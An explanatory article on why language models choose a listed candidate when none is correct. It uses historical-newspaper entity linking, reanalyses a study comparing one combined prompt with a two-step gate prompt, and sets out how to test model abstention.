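# Why language models pick a listed candidate when none is right, and what separate prompts change

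## Choosing from a list that may not contain the answer

Many computer systems use a language model to choose from a short list. A search step gathers possible answers, called the candidate set, and the system asks the model to pick the right one. When the set doesn't contain the right answer, the model should reject the whole list, for instance by answering "none of the above". This is called an abstention. Language models often pick a wrong candidate instead.

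The problem is easy to see in entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base, which is a catalogue of people, places, works and other things. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, is a large public knowledge base whose entries have identifiers beginning with Q. Historians and librarians use entity linking to find every mention of a person across thousands of scanned pages, however the name is spelled.

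### A name in an old newspaper

A historical German-language newspaper contains a sentence about "Fräulein Marie Pospischil", an actress at the Czech theatre in Prague. The sentence is in NewsEye, a collection of digitised newspapers in which human annotators marked names and linked them to Wikidata where they could. *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (Nguyen, Boros and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage system that does this linking automatically.

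In the first stage, the search, a language model reads the name in its context and proposes up to five names under which Wikidata might list the person, allowing for scanning errors and old spellings. The system discards proposals that match no entry, then adds any entries that annotators had linked to the same name in the training data. In the second stage, another model receives the name, the surrounding text and the candidates with their descriptions. It returns one candidate or the label NIL, which means the name has no entry in the knowledge base.

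Suppose the search for Marie Pospischil returns three entries: Marie Pospíšilová, a Czech stage actress; Vlasta Pospíšilová, an animator born in 1935; and Kateřina Pospíšilová, a model and actress born in 1983. The first name, the profession and the period all point to the first entry. Other names are harder to identify. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quartet "from Naumann" in an English music periodical of 1824. Wikipedia lists more than 30 possible Naumanns, and a reader has to narrow them down to people connected with music and born before the periodical appeared.

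### NIL and the entry that the search missed

Without Marie Pospíšilová, the list contains only the animator and the model. This is a missing-answer case, which can arise in two ways.

Wikidata may have no entry for the actress. *Learn to Not Link* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the byline of Peter Blackburn, a journalist reporting from Brussels in 1996. The candidates are a bishop, a member of parliament and a badminton player, all named Peter Blackburn, so the correct label is NIL. NIL also applies to phrases that name no particular thing, such as "the householder" in a passage about the stages of Hindu life, for which the candidates are a film and a novel.

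Alternatively, the entry exists but the search missed it, perhaps because the newspaper's German spelling, Pospischil, is too different from the Czech one. *GenDecider* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates this case from NIL and calls it "None of the Candidates".

The model cannot tell from the prompt whether the correct entry is missing only from its list or from Wikidata altogether. In both cases it receives the same sentence and the same two wrong candidates, so the chance of each output is the same, and the correct output is to abstain. Zhu and colleagues relied on this equivalence when they built their dataset. They took a random tenth of the items that had a correct entry, deleted that entry from the candidates and relabelled the items NIL.

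An abstention calls for a new entry in the knowledge base if the answer is truly NIL, but for another search if the search failed. The difference also affects scoring, because a NIL label describes the knowledge base at one moment. NewsEye's annotators labelled Marie Pospischil NIL, either because Wikidata had no entry for her then or because they had not confirmed one. Wikidata now has Marie Pospíšilová (Q12035450), and the model that Nguyen and colleagues trained linked the name to her, which is plausible but counts as an error under the old label.

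The right answer is often missing from the list, either because the name has no entry in the knowledge base or because the search failed to find the entry. In the music periodicals that Graciotti and colleagues annotated, 30% of the names have no Wikidata entry. Among names that do have an entry, the search that Nguyen and colleagues ran put it on the list in 82.6% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the collection and language. Searches do worse on obscure material. Zhou and colleagues tested a standard keyword search on encyclopedias of fictional worlds and report that its 64 candidates included the right one for only 61% of names in the card game Yu-Gi-Oh! and 83% in the Forgotten Realms fantasy setting.

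A longer list helps up to a point. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) tested keyword search on nine English datasets. The search ranked the right entry first for 65.7% of names, in the top eight for 87.2% and in the top sixteen for 90.4%. Going from eight candidates to sixteen added the right entry for only about three more names in a hundred. It also gives the model more wrong entries to choose from, and *LELA* (2026), which describes another entity-linking system, reports that selection accuracy falls as lists grow. A longer list therefore cannot remove the need to abstain, and for a true NIL there is no right entry to add.

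Other tasks also involve choosing from a list that may not contain the answer. A multiple-choice question may offer "none of the above", and *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) produces missing-answer cases by deleting the correct option. In relation extraction, a model classifies how two names in a text are related, such as the people and places in *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026). A "no relation" label can cover pairs that the text does not connect. Record matching looks for the same person or company in two files. When *EnsembleLink* (2026) matched political candidates to voter records, narrowing the search by last name sometimes excluded the true match.

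### One prompt or two

A developer can use a combined prompt, which asks the model to choose a candidate but also allows it to abstain. Polat and colleagues tell the model to select the candidate that best fits the context and, if none clearly matches, to output "None of the candidates". One of their examples is a football report from 1996 in which China suffers a surprise defeat. The candidates include the country, its history, its economy, the novelist China Miéville, a pop band and bone china.

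The alternative is a two-step chain of prompts. The first prompt, the gate, shows the model the sentence about Marie Pospischil and the candidates, and asks only whether any candidate is the person mentioned. If the answer is no, the system records an abstention and stops. If the answer is yes, the selection prompt then asks which candidate it is.

Either design can fail in three ways. The model may choose the animator when the actress is on the list (a selection error), choose the animator when the actress is absent (a forced choice), or abstain when the actress is on the list (a false abstention). People make forced choices too. A mention of the "Court Magazine" in an 1833 periodical should have been labelled NIL, but one of two annotators working for Graciotti and colleagues linked it to *La Belle Assemblée*, a different magazine that had merged into the "Court Magazine".

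### Counting abstentions

The simplest check compares how often a model abstains with how often the answer is missing. That check can mislead badly. Take 100 names, 30 of them with no correct candidate on the list, and a model that abstains exactly 30 times:

| | Abstains | Picks the right candidate | Picks a wrong candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer listed | 18 | 45 | 7 | 70 |
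| Right answer missing | 12 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 45 | 25 | 100 |

Abstention recall is the share of missing-answer cases in which the model abstains, here 12 of 30, or 40%. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that are right, also 12 of 30. The two are always equal when the number of abstentions equals the number of missing answers. The model's overall abstention rate matches the rate of missing answers exactly, yet it makes 18 forced choices and 18 false abstentions. Abstaining on 30 names drawn at random would catch 9 of the missing answers on average, only 3 fewer than the model caught.

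The best of the three search methods that Polat and colleagues tried left the right entry off the list for 4.9% of names. With that method, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini abstained on 4.4% of names. Its abstention precision was 49.4% and its recall 42.9%, averaged over the nine datasets. About half of its abstentions were on lists that contained the answer, and it picked a candidate in more than half of the cases where the answer was missing. Qwen3-32B, an open model, abstained more often than it needed to, on 6.5% of names, but its recall was only slightly higher, at 43.5%.

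Precision also depends on the missing-answer rate, the share of items whose answer is not on the list. A prompt might lead a model to abstain correctly on 80% of missing-answer items and wrongly on 10% of the others. If 30 answers in 100 are missing, the model abstains correctly 24 times and wrongly 7 times on average, for a precision of 77%. If only 2 in 100 are missing, it abstains correctly 1.6 times and wrongly 9.8 times on average, and precision falls to 14%, even though its abstention rates on the two kinds of item haven't changed. Compared with never abstaining, the prompt prevents 24 forced choices in the first case and loses at most 7 correct answers. In the second case, it prevents fewer than two forced choices and could lose nearly ten correct answers.

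Published scores need some care for a related reason. The usual F1 score for entity linking, a single figure that combines precision and recall over all the links, covers only names that have an entry and treats every abstention on them as an error, including those where the search had failed. Polat and colleagues add a version that gives credit for correct abstentions:

F1 = (C + A) / (C + A + ½E)

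Here C is the number of correct picks, A the number of correct abstentions and E the number of errors of all three kinds. For the table above, the formula gives 57 / (57 + 21.5), or 72.6%, although the model handled only 57 names in 100 correctly. Counting correct abstentions as successes raises the score of GPT-5.4-mini with keyword search from 86.3 to 90.7.

### The claim about separate prompts

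In *It's All About the Confidence*, Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026) used historical texts to compare a single prompt, which asks a model both to decide whether the list contains the answer and to choose a candidate, with a chain of two prompts that separates these tasks. They concluded that the combined prompt produces "a bias toward selecting existing candidates", so models abstain too rarely, and that separate prompts help on collections where many answers are missing.

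Other results make the first half of this plausible. Polat and colleagues used a combined prompt throughout, with six models and three search methods, and abstention recall never exceeded 56%. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models rarely choose "None of the Above" on multiple-choice questions, even when it is correct.

How often models pick a wrong option when none is right varies widely. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the correct answers from multiple-choice questions and told eleven models that they could answer "none". The models still picked a wrong option on 12% to 97.5% of the questions. The rate also depends on the wrong options listed. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random wrong choices, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from a dataset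 of European Court of Human Rights cases, which kept the wrong choices that originally accompanied the right answer.

A model with low recall under a combined prompt might do no better with a gate. To find out whether combining the two requests caused the low recall, a test has to run the same model on the same lists under both designs. It also has to count false abstentions, because a gate that answered "no" to everything would score 100% on recall but lose every correct link.

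## The experiment that compared one prompt with two

Santini and colleagues built MHEL-LLaMo, a system that links names in historical texts to Wikidata without any training on annotated examples. They had to choose between a combined prompt and a two-step chain, and decide whether the language model should handle every name or only those that are hard for the search. They ran all four combinations on twelve test sets and based their claim about combined prompts on the resulting scores.

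### The search, the models and the texts

The search uses BELA, an existing multilingual model that turns a name and its surrounding text into a vector, a long list of numbers. BELA also has a vector for each Wikidata entity it covers, drawn from Wikipedia in 97 languages. It multiplies the name's vector by each entity's vector, number by number, and adds up the results. The entities with the highest totals become the candidates, and the totals serve as confidence scores. A lookup table then supplies each candidate's label, description, type and earliest date in Wikidata, so that the language model can, for example, rule out a person born after the newspaper appeared.

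Santini and colleagues chose the length of the candidate list separately for each test set. They used development data, annotated text set aside for such choices, to measure how often the right entry was in the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. They stopped lengthening the list when ten more candidates raised that rate by less than one percentage point. They settled on 20 candidates for eight test sets, 30 for two and 50 for two.

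Three open models chose among the candidates. Mistral-Small-24B handled English, French, German and Italian, Google's Gemma-3-27B handled Swedish, and Poro-2-8B handled Finnish. The numbers in the names are billions of parameters, so all three are small by current standards. The experiment used only one model per language, so a poor result in Swedish could come from the language or from Gemma.

The texts come from four collections:

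- AJMC contains 19th-century scholarly commentaries on Greek classics, with 1,090 names in the test data, of which 2.41% are NIL.
- HIPE-2020 contains Swiss, Luxembourgish and American newspapers, with 3,196 names, 25.97% of them NIL.
- MHERCL is the set of music periodicals that Graciotti and colleagues annotated, with 4,801 names, 29% of them NIL.
- NewsEye, the newspaper collection with the Marie Pospischil sentence, has 6,226 names, 43.4% of them NIL.

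The commentaries have few NIL names because they mostly mention mythological figures, scholars and literary works, according to *Extended Overview of HIPE-2022* (Ehrmann, Romanello and colleagues, 2022), which describes a competition that used three of these collections. Newspapers, by contrast, mention many obscure people.

### The threshold

In two of the four versions, every name goes to the language model. In the other two, the system first checks the score of the best candidate. If the score reaches a threshold, the system links the name to that candidate without using the language model.

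Santini and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of BELA's correct predictions on the development data, so about half of the names that BELA gets right skip the language model. This saves computing time and prevents the model from spoiling links that were already correct. However, a NIL name whose best candidate scores above the threshold also skips the language model, so it gets a wrong link with no chance of an abstention.

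The score is a better guide on the commentaries, where its correlation with correct predictions is between 0.53 and 0.66, than on the music periodicals, where it is between 0.32 and 0.39. Santini and colleagues attribute the low figures to obscure musicians and venues that rarely appeared in BELA's training data.

### The two prompts

In the gate prompt, the model receives the text with the name marked, the document's language, date and genre, and the list of candidates. It must answer yes or no to whether the marked name corresponds to one of the candidates. In the selection prompt, the model receives the same material and must choose the most appropriate entity, giving its Wikipedia title and Wikidata identifier in JSON, a format for structured data.

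The selection prompt also lets the model abstain. It includes the sentence "Pay attention that the list of candidates may not include the entity mentioned" and an instruction to return an empty JSON object if no candidate matches with high confidence. The system records an empty object as NIL.

The "single" condition in the experiment is this selection prompt alone, and the chain adds a yes/no question before it. Both conditions therefore warn the model that the answer may be missing and give it a way to say so.

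The two prompts also differ in wording. The selection prompt first describes the task as selecting an entity from a list. Permission to abstain comes only near the end, after a template with blank fields for a title and an identifier. That may encourage the model to fill in the fields. But only the selection prompt requires "high confidence" in a match, which should make abstaining more likely. The model can answer the gate with one word, but it must answer the selection prompt with a correctly formatted object.

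### The scores

The system gives exactly one output for each name, either an entry or NIL, and a correct NIL counts as a correct answer, so the F1 scores below are close to the share of names the system got right. The rows are ordered from the lowest share of NIL names to the highest. Santini and colleagues give only one NIL share per collection, so the shares by language come from Ehrmann and colleagues, whose counts differ slightly. For MHERCL, the table repeats the share for the whole collection in each language's row.

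| Test set | NIL share | F1 without threshold, single → chain | Difference | F1 with threshold, single → chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJMC German | 1.8% | 0.521 → 0.485 | −0.036 | 0.521 → 0.479 | −0.042 |
| AJMC English | 2.6% | 0.496 → 0.470 | −0.026 | 0.476 → 0.463 | −0.013 |
| AJMC French | 2.8% | 0.635 → 0.570 | −0.065 | 0.600 → 0.570 | −0.030 |
| HIPE-2020 German | 17.4% | 0.615 → 0.587 | −0.028 | 0.618 → 0.620 | +0.002 |
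| HIPE-2020 French | 20.2% | 0.692 → 0.679 | −0.013 | 0.672 → 0.687 | +0.015 |
| MHERCL English | 29% | 0.700 → 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.650 → 0.670 | +0.020 |
| MHERCL Italian | 29% | 0.685 → 0.698 | +0.013 | 0.627 → 0.629 | +0.002 |
| NewsEye Swedish | 35.4% | 0.504 → 0.518 | +0.014 | 0.504 → 0.521 | +0.017 |
| HIPE-2020 English | 40.3% | 0.672 → 0.723 | +0.051 | 0.615 → 0.686 | +0.071 |
| NewsEye French | 44.8% | 0.593 → 0.647 | +0.054 | 0.584 → 0.662 | +0.078 |
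| NewsEye Finnish | 47.5% | 0.470 → 0.509 | +0.039 | 0.453 → 0.479 | +0.026 |
| NewsEye German | 48.5% | 0.488 → 0.556 | +0.068 | 0.444 → 0.556 | +0.112 |

On AJMC, where almost every name has an entry, the chain loses all six comparisons. On the other nine test sets, it wins every comparison when the threshold is used. Without the threshold, it wins six, ties one and loses two.

Santini and colleagues write that the chain "consistently outperforms the single prompt approach" on collections with many NIL names, including HIPE-2020. This is true of the versions with the threshold, but without it the chain scores higher than the single prompt on HIPE-2020 only in English, and lower in German and French. The NIL shares help explain this difference, since 40% of the English names are NIL but only 17% of the German and 20% of the French ones. Across the whole table, the chain's advantage without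 the threshold closely tracks the NIL share.

The chain's clean sweep with the threshold is partly due to the threshold lowering the single prompt's score on nine of the twelve test sets and raising it on only one. A developer who preferred a single prompt would normally leave the threshold out. If each design uses the setting that suits it better, the chain wins seven of the nine comparisons outside AJMC, ties on MHERCL English and loses narrowly on HIPE-2020 French, by 0.687 to 0.692.

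Some of the differences are tiny. The gain of 0.002 on HIPE-2020 German amounts to about two names out of 1,147. If one design were right and the other wrong on a tenth of the names, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.009 on that test set and 0.013 on the 604 Swedish names, where the chain leads by 0.014 or 0.017. The real uncertainty is larger, because names from the same article tend to be all right or all wrong. The gains on NewsEye German and French are much harder to explain by chance. Without the threshold, the chain got a net 160 more names right out of about 2,400 in German, and 140 more out of about 2,500 in French.

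Adding the gate also helps less than adding the language model. On HIPE-2020 English, BELA alone scores 0.418, the single prompt raises that to 0.672, and the gate raises it to 0.723. The system's best versions beat most earlier systems, but Nguyen and colleagues have since beaten all seven of its newspaper scores with a trained selector.

This gate helped this system on newspapers in which a third or more of the names were NIL. Santini and colleagues credit the separation itself, writing that models "require explicit, separate prompting" to identify NIL names. But any change that makes a system abstain more often will tend to help where many answers are missing and hurt where few are, so the rising pattern in the table would appear whether or not separating the tasks caused the extra abstentions.

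### A second chance to abstain

An obvious candidate for that something else is the chain's extra opportunity to abstain. The chain can abstain when the gate returns no or when the selection prompt returns an empty object, while the single-prompt condition can abstain only by returning an empty object.

Let *g* be the probability that the gate answers no, and let *a* be the probability that the selection prompt returns an empty object for a name that has passed the gate. Then for the chain

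P(abstain) = g + (1 − g)a

For the single condition, the names that the gate would have rejected go to the selection prompt too. Let *b* be the probability that it returns an empty object for one of those. Then for the single prompt

P(abstain) = gb + (1 − g)a

The chain's probability of abstaining is higher by g(1 − b), which can't be negative. If the selection prompt gives the same output for a name whether or not a gate came first, the chain abstains on every name the single prompt does, plus any the gate adds, so it can't abstain less often.

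Suppose the selection prompt alone abstains on 40 of 100 missing-answer cases. The gate rejects 50 of the 100, including 30 of those 40. Of the 50 cases that pass the gate, the selection prompt abstains on the other 10. So *g* is 0.5, *a* is 10/50 or 0.2, and the chain abstains on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the cases. *a* has to be measured on the cases that pass the gate, because using the single prompt's overall rate of 40% would count some abstentions twice and give 70%.

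In this example, abstention recall rises from 40% to 60% even though the gate fails to detect half of the missing answers and the model responds to the selection prompt exactly as before. Even a gate that ignored the text and rejected a random 30% of names would raise recall from 40% to 58%. The chain is therefore almost guaranteed to have higher recall, so higher recall isn't evidence that combining the two tasks had hurt the model's performance.

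The same formula applies when the right answer is on the list, and there the extra abstentions are errors. F1 reflects both effects. The gate can only turn a pick into a NIL, which has one of three results:

- The pick was a forced choice on a NIL name, and the system gains a correct answer.
- The pick was right, and the system loses a correct answer.
- The pick was wrong although the name has an entry, and the score stays the same.

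The difference in F1 is the number of gains minus the number of losses, divided by the number of names. On HIPE-2020 German without the threshold, the gate removed correct links more often than it repaired forced choices, by roughly 30 names.

F1 is a better test of the gate than recall, since a gate has to choose well to raise it. A random gate moves the score towards that of a system that answers NIL every time, which equals the NIL share. On most of the test sets, this would clearly lower the score. On NewsEye Finnish, however, answering NIL every time would score about 0.475, slightly above the single prompt's 0.470, and on NewsEye German it would score about 0.485, against 0.488. On these two sets, even random extra abstentions would barely change the score. The chain's 0.556 in German is well above both figures, so the gate there did pick out NIL names better than chance. A second request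 to the same selection prompt, or a stricter version of it, might have done so too.

Names that score above the threshold skip the language model, so both designs give them the same answer. Subtracting the difference between the designs with the threshold from the difference without it therefore gives the chain's gain or loss on those names alone. For HIPE-2020 German, this is −0.028 − 0.002 = −0.030. The result is negative on nine of the twelve test sets, so the gate mostly did net harm on names that the search scored highly. The threshold prevented this harm because those names skipped the gate.

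This subtraction is valid only if both designs used the same threshold, which is uncertain for two test sets. The paper lists thresholds of 21.5 for NewsEye German and 20.43 for NewsEye Swedish. The project's code repository, *MHEL-LLAMO*, by sntcristian, gives 25 on both for the best version, which is the chain. A threshold of 25 would let fewer names skip the model. If the single prompt ran with the lower value, the largest gain in the table, 0.112, comes partly from the different threshold. The scores would fit that explanation, since on NewsEye German the threshold lowered the single prompt's score by 0.044 and did not lower the chain's. Without these two test sets, the subtraction gives a negative result on seven of ten.

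### Missing recall figures

The claim is about how often models abstain, so abstention recall would be the natural evidence. Santini and colleagues write that the chain "consistently yields higher recall for NIL prediction", but they report recall only for the best version on each test set. The best version is a chain on eight test sets and a single prompt on four (HIPE-2020 French and the three from AJMC), so no test set has recall figures for both.

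The figures they do give are mixed. The chain's recall on NIL names is about 80% on HIPE-2020 English and on both MHERCL sets, between 51% and 64% on four others, and 18.4% in Swedish. The Swedish set has 604 names, 35.4% of them NIL, so the chain caught about 39 of 214 NIL names and linked the other 175 to wrong entries. Separate prompting plainly didn't fix the problem there. Santini and colleagues suggest that Gemma has an intrinsic bias against answering NIL. The single prompt's recall in Swedish was presumably 18.4% or lower, since the chain must abstain at least as often as the single prompt.

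On HIPE-2020 French, the single prompt reached a recall of 62.4% and a precision of 69.3%. Dividing recall by precision gives 0.90 abstentions per name labelled NIL, so the prompt abstained nearly as often as it should have. On the AJMC sets, it abstained too often. The German figures are consistent with 29 abstentions, only 3 of them on the 7 names labelled NIL. The single prompt outperformed the separate prompts on these test sets, so they probably make it look better than it is. But they show that a single prompt doesn't always lead to too few abstentions, even with the same model.

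### Scoring and outdated labels

Some of those 29 abstentions may have been sensible. Santini and colleagues followed the scoring of the HIPE-2022 competition. According to *HIPE 2022 evaluation results* (2022), the strict score considers only a system's top prediction, either NIL or a Wikidata identifier. As with the usual F1, an abstention after a failed search and a forced choice both count as errors. F1 is therefore the same either way, but only abstaining lowers the precision of NIL answers.

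The experiment therefore rewards abstention only for true NIL names and ignores it when the search has failed. That could matter a good deal on AJMC, because the rule for choosing list lengths chose the maximum of 50 candidates for the German and English commentaries. This means that right entries were still turning up far down the list, and more may have been beyond the 50th candidate. The true missing-answer rate there could be well above 2.41%, and Santini and colleagues do not report how often BELA's lists contained the right entry.

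Some of the NIL labels are also wrong. Santini and colleagues examined 100 predictions that the scoring had marked wrong, 25 from each collection, and found that 18 were correct. In most of these, annotators had labelled a name NIL but the system found an entry for it, as happened with Marie Pospischil. Others involve duplicate entries, such as the two that Wikidata has for Sophocles. Eight of the 18 were among the 25 predictions sampled from NewsEye.

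Outdated NIL labels favour the chain. If the annotators labelled an actress NIL and the single prompt correctly links her to her entry, it loses a point, while the chain gains one if its gate wrongly rejects that entry. NewsEye has both the largest gains for the chain and the most labels of this kind in the sample, so part of those gains may come from the gate rejecting correct links. Finding out how large a part would require checking the names on which the two designs disagree.

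Finally, each score comes from one run. Santini, van Erp and Alam confirm this in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), a form published with the paper, and say they did it to reduce computing costs. All the experiments together took about 60 hours of graphics-card time, so a few repetitions would have been feasible.

### Runs that would settle the question

A useful first step, which needs no new prompts, is to match the outputs of the single and chain versions name by name and list every pick that the gate overturned. A person could then check whether each pick was a forced choice, a correct link or a correct link with an outdated label. This would also give *g*, *a* and *b* directly, both for names whose answer is on the list and for names whose answer is missing.

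Each design should have one chance to abstain, so that the comparison isolates the effect of separating the tasks. The chain would keep its gate, but its selection prompt would no longer warn about missing answers or allow an empty object. The single prompt would stay the same. If the chain still caught more missing answers, with no more false abstentions, a second chance to abstain could not explain the difference.

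In the opposite control, the system would send the selection prompt twice, with the candidates in a different order the second time, and record NIL if either output is empty. If the results matched those of the original chain, the gate's yes/no question would have contributed only another chance to abstain.

A third run would put the gate's question, word for word, at the top of a combined prompt, with a yes/no field for the answer before the field for the chosen entry. This would separate the effect of asking the question explicitly from the effect of asking it in a separate prompt. If the combined prompt did as well as the chain, developers could avoid a second call to the model.

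All these comparisons would need several runs, and they should count abstentions as correct when the search has failed. It would also help to compare the designs at equal rates of abstention, for instance by raising the confidence required in the single prompt until it produces as many abstentions as the chain. If the chain were still right more often about which names to reject, that would be good evidence for separate prompts; otherwise, a stricter single prompt would do the same job.

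## How to test whether a model abstains when it should

Whichever prompt a developer uses, measuring how well a model abstains takes two sets of lists, some with the right answer on them and some without. The test has five steps:

1. Collect lists on which the right answer is missing, or make them by deleting it.
2. Check that nothing left on those lists is also right.
3. Find out which items the model gets right when the answer is there.
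4. Run the intact lists under the same prompt, to count false abstentions.
5. Report the abstention rate, abstention precision and abstention recall together.

Published studies often skip one or more of these steps, which makes their figures easy to misread.

### Finding or making missing-answer cases

Real cases come from a system's own search. Polat and colleagues counted a name as a missing-answer case if the annotators' answer was not on its list of candidates. The system will face such cases in use, but a good search produces few of them. If it misses the right entry for 4.9% of names, 1,000 annotated names yield only 49 cases.

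In a removal test, the tester takes an item with a known answer, deletes the right option and checks whether the model abstains. The tester can make as many cases this way as they want. Lists with and without the answer should be equally long, so that the model can't use length to detect the deletion. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* describes a test that keeps the number of options fixed for this reason. In entity linking, the tester can replace the deleted option with the next candidate from the search.

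The resulting lists differ somewhat from real search failures. A search that finds Marie Pospíšilová will probably also return other people with her surname, who stay on the list when the tester deletes her. A search that misses her because of the German spelling may return nothing close, so the removal test may be harder than real use. But the test also includes only names that the search could find, which tend to be the easier ones. Testing with both removal lists and real search failures avoids having to guess which effect is larger.

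Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, ran a variant of the removal test on 28 models. They took four-option exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and replaced the right option with "None of the above". In a control version they replaced a wrong option instead, so the right answer was still listed. The models averaged 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% on the control version and 35.0% when "None of the above" was right. Having the phrase on the list therefore lowered accuracy only a little, and most of the drop came when the models had to choose it.

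DeepSeek-V3 did best, though its score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores fell from 93.4% to 59.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 89.2% to 48.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 80.2% to 20.6% for Claude 3 Haiku. Six of the 28 models, including Claude 3 Haiku, scored below the 25% that random guessing would give. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

People also find such questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. The students and the models answered different questions, so the two drops can't be compared in size. But a lower score on a removal test doesn't by itself show a fault peculiar to language models.

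### Checking that nothing else is right

Deleting the best answer can make the second-best a reasonable choice. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", and another option is "an embryo", the stage just before. If "a fetus" is deleted, a model that picks "an embryo" has hardly failed to abstain.

Tam and colleagues therefore kept only questions with a single exact answer and dropped those whose options form a sequence, such as a series of needle sizes. They also left out the questions on moral scenarios because the answers are too subjective. GPT-4o did most of the sorting. It accepted an average of 73% of the questions in science and mathematics subjects and 50% in the social sciences.

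People checked a sample of 200 questions and agreed with GPT-4o on 72.4% of them. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for this sample. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can't be higher than the raw agreement, and one of the two figures must be wrong. If 72.4% is right, a fair number of unsuitable questions probably remained in the test, and some of the models' forced choices were defensible.

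Real missing-answer cases need the same check. In Polat and colleagues' example of a 1996 football report, the right entry for "Asian Cup" is that year's tournament, but the candidates also include an entry for the competition in general. If the search had missed the 1996 entry, many users would accept the general one, although the scoring would count picking it as a forced choice.

The labels on intact lists can be just as debatable. In the same report, the model rejected all 16 candidates for "China", including the country. Polat and colleagues call this a false abstention, but a reader who took the name to mean the football team might well have rejected the list too.

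Models can do a first screening. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, three models each receive a question, its right answer and the other options, and name any other option that also answers the question. If two of the three name one, the question is flagged. The tester can then compare the forced-choice rate with and without the flagged questions. If the rate barely changes, second-best answers are not causing it.

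### Items the model can solve

A model that picks a wrong option from a list without the answer might have picked the same option from the intact list. If so, the error shows a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to notice that the answer is missing. The remedy is to run the intact item first and keep it only if the model gets it right. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* uses a stricter test that requires a right answer in all of several runs, which removes most lucky guesses.

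An earlier study, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), also restricted the test to questions that models answer consistently. Most models still did far worse when "None of the above" replaced the right option. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were exceptions, although GPT-4o-mini lost 40 percentage points in Tam and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions, and some prompts in the 2024 study included worked examples in which "None of the above" was correct.

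Average scores can give a lower limit on the problem even without results for each question. In the test by Tam and colleagues, the models got 26.2% of the original questions wrong and 65.0% of the altered ones. They can have missed at most 26.2% of the questions in both forms, so they answered at least 65.0 − 26.2 = 38.8% correctly when the answer was listed and incorrectly when it wasn't. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, but missing knowledge cannot explain most of the fall in accuracy.

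Restricting the test to items a model has solved gives each model a different and easier set of questions. The restricted figure is useful for diagnosing the cause of forced choices, but a developer who wants to predict how many of them users will see should count the unsolved items as well.

### Running the intact lists too

A model that rejects every list gets perfect recall, so the test also needs lists that still contain the right answer, with the same option to abstain. For example, Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with and without a right answer. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when the phrase had replaced a wrong option.

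That improves the average score only if more than about 24% of the answers are missing. The score rises from 46.3% to 56.2% when half are missing, but falls from 62.3% to 54.9% when only 5% are.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) pairs the two tests on models that process images. Each question showed a photograph of a bird or dog and offered four descriptions of different species or breeds. In one version, the researchers kept the right answer and added "None of the above" as a fifth option. In the other, they removed the right answer, leaving three wrong descriptions and "None of the above". They ran both versions with and without the species or breed names in the descriptions.

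The table gives the percentage of right answers when all the descriptions are long and detailed. In the last column, the only right answer is "None of the above".

| Photographs and options | Model | Answer listed | Answer listed, "none" added | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9 | 64.1 | 3.2 |
| | InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5 | 59.3 | 17.7 |
| Dogs, no names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.8 | 63.0 | 3.8 |
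| | InternVL2.5-8B | 57.5 | 48.8 | 33.5 |
| Birds, with names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
| | InternVL2.5-8B | 61.4 | 55.7 | 23.0 |
| Dogs, with names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.3 | 76.3 | 11.3 |
| | InternVL2.5-8B | 59.3 | 50.7 | 32.5 |
| Dogs, unrelated wrong options | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |
| | InternVL2.5-8B | 100 | 94.7 | 100 |

Random guessing would score 25% in the last column. Qwen almost never abstained on photographs of birds or dogs without names, which is far worse than chance. Its score also barely fell when "None of the above" was only an extra option. InternVL abstained more often in both situations, and its scores on the removal test were close to chance. Neither model distinguished the two situations well.

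When the wrong options came from unrelated subjects instead, both models abstained every time the answer was missing, much as in the test with random wrong choices in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*. A removal test with random wrong options therefore reveals little about a system whose search returns similar candidates. Even on these easy questions, InternVL lost about 5 points when "None of the above" was added to lists that contained the answer.

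Atabuzzaman and colleagues also blurred the photographs while keeping the right answer on the list. InternVL chose "None of the above" for 85% to 97% of them, and Qwen for 5% to 10%. The researchers regard InternVL's response as appropriate, since a blurred photograph may not show enough to decide. Strictly, though, these are false abstentions because the right answer was listed, and InternVL abstained far more readily over a blurred image than over a missing answer. A test on historical newspapers could separate badly scanned passages from clean ones, to see whether the model abstains more when the scan is bad or when the right answer is missing.

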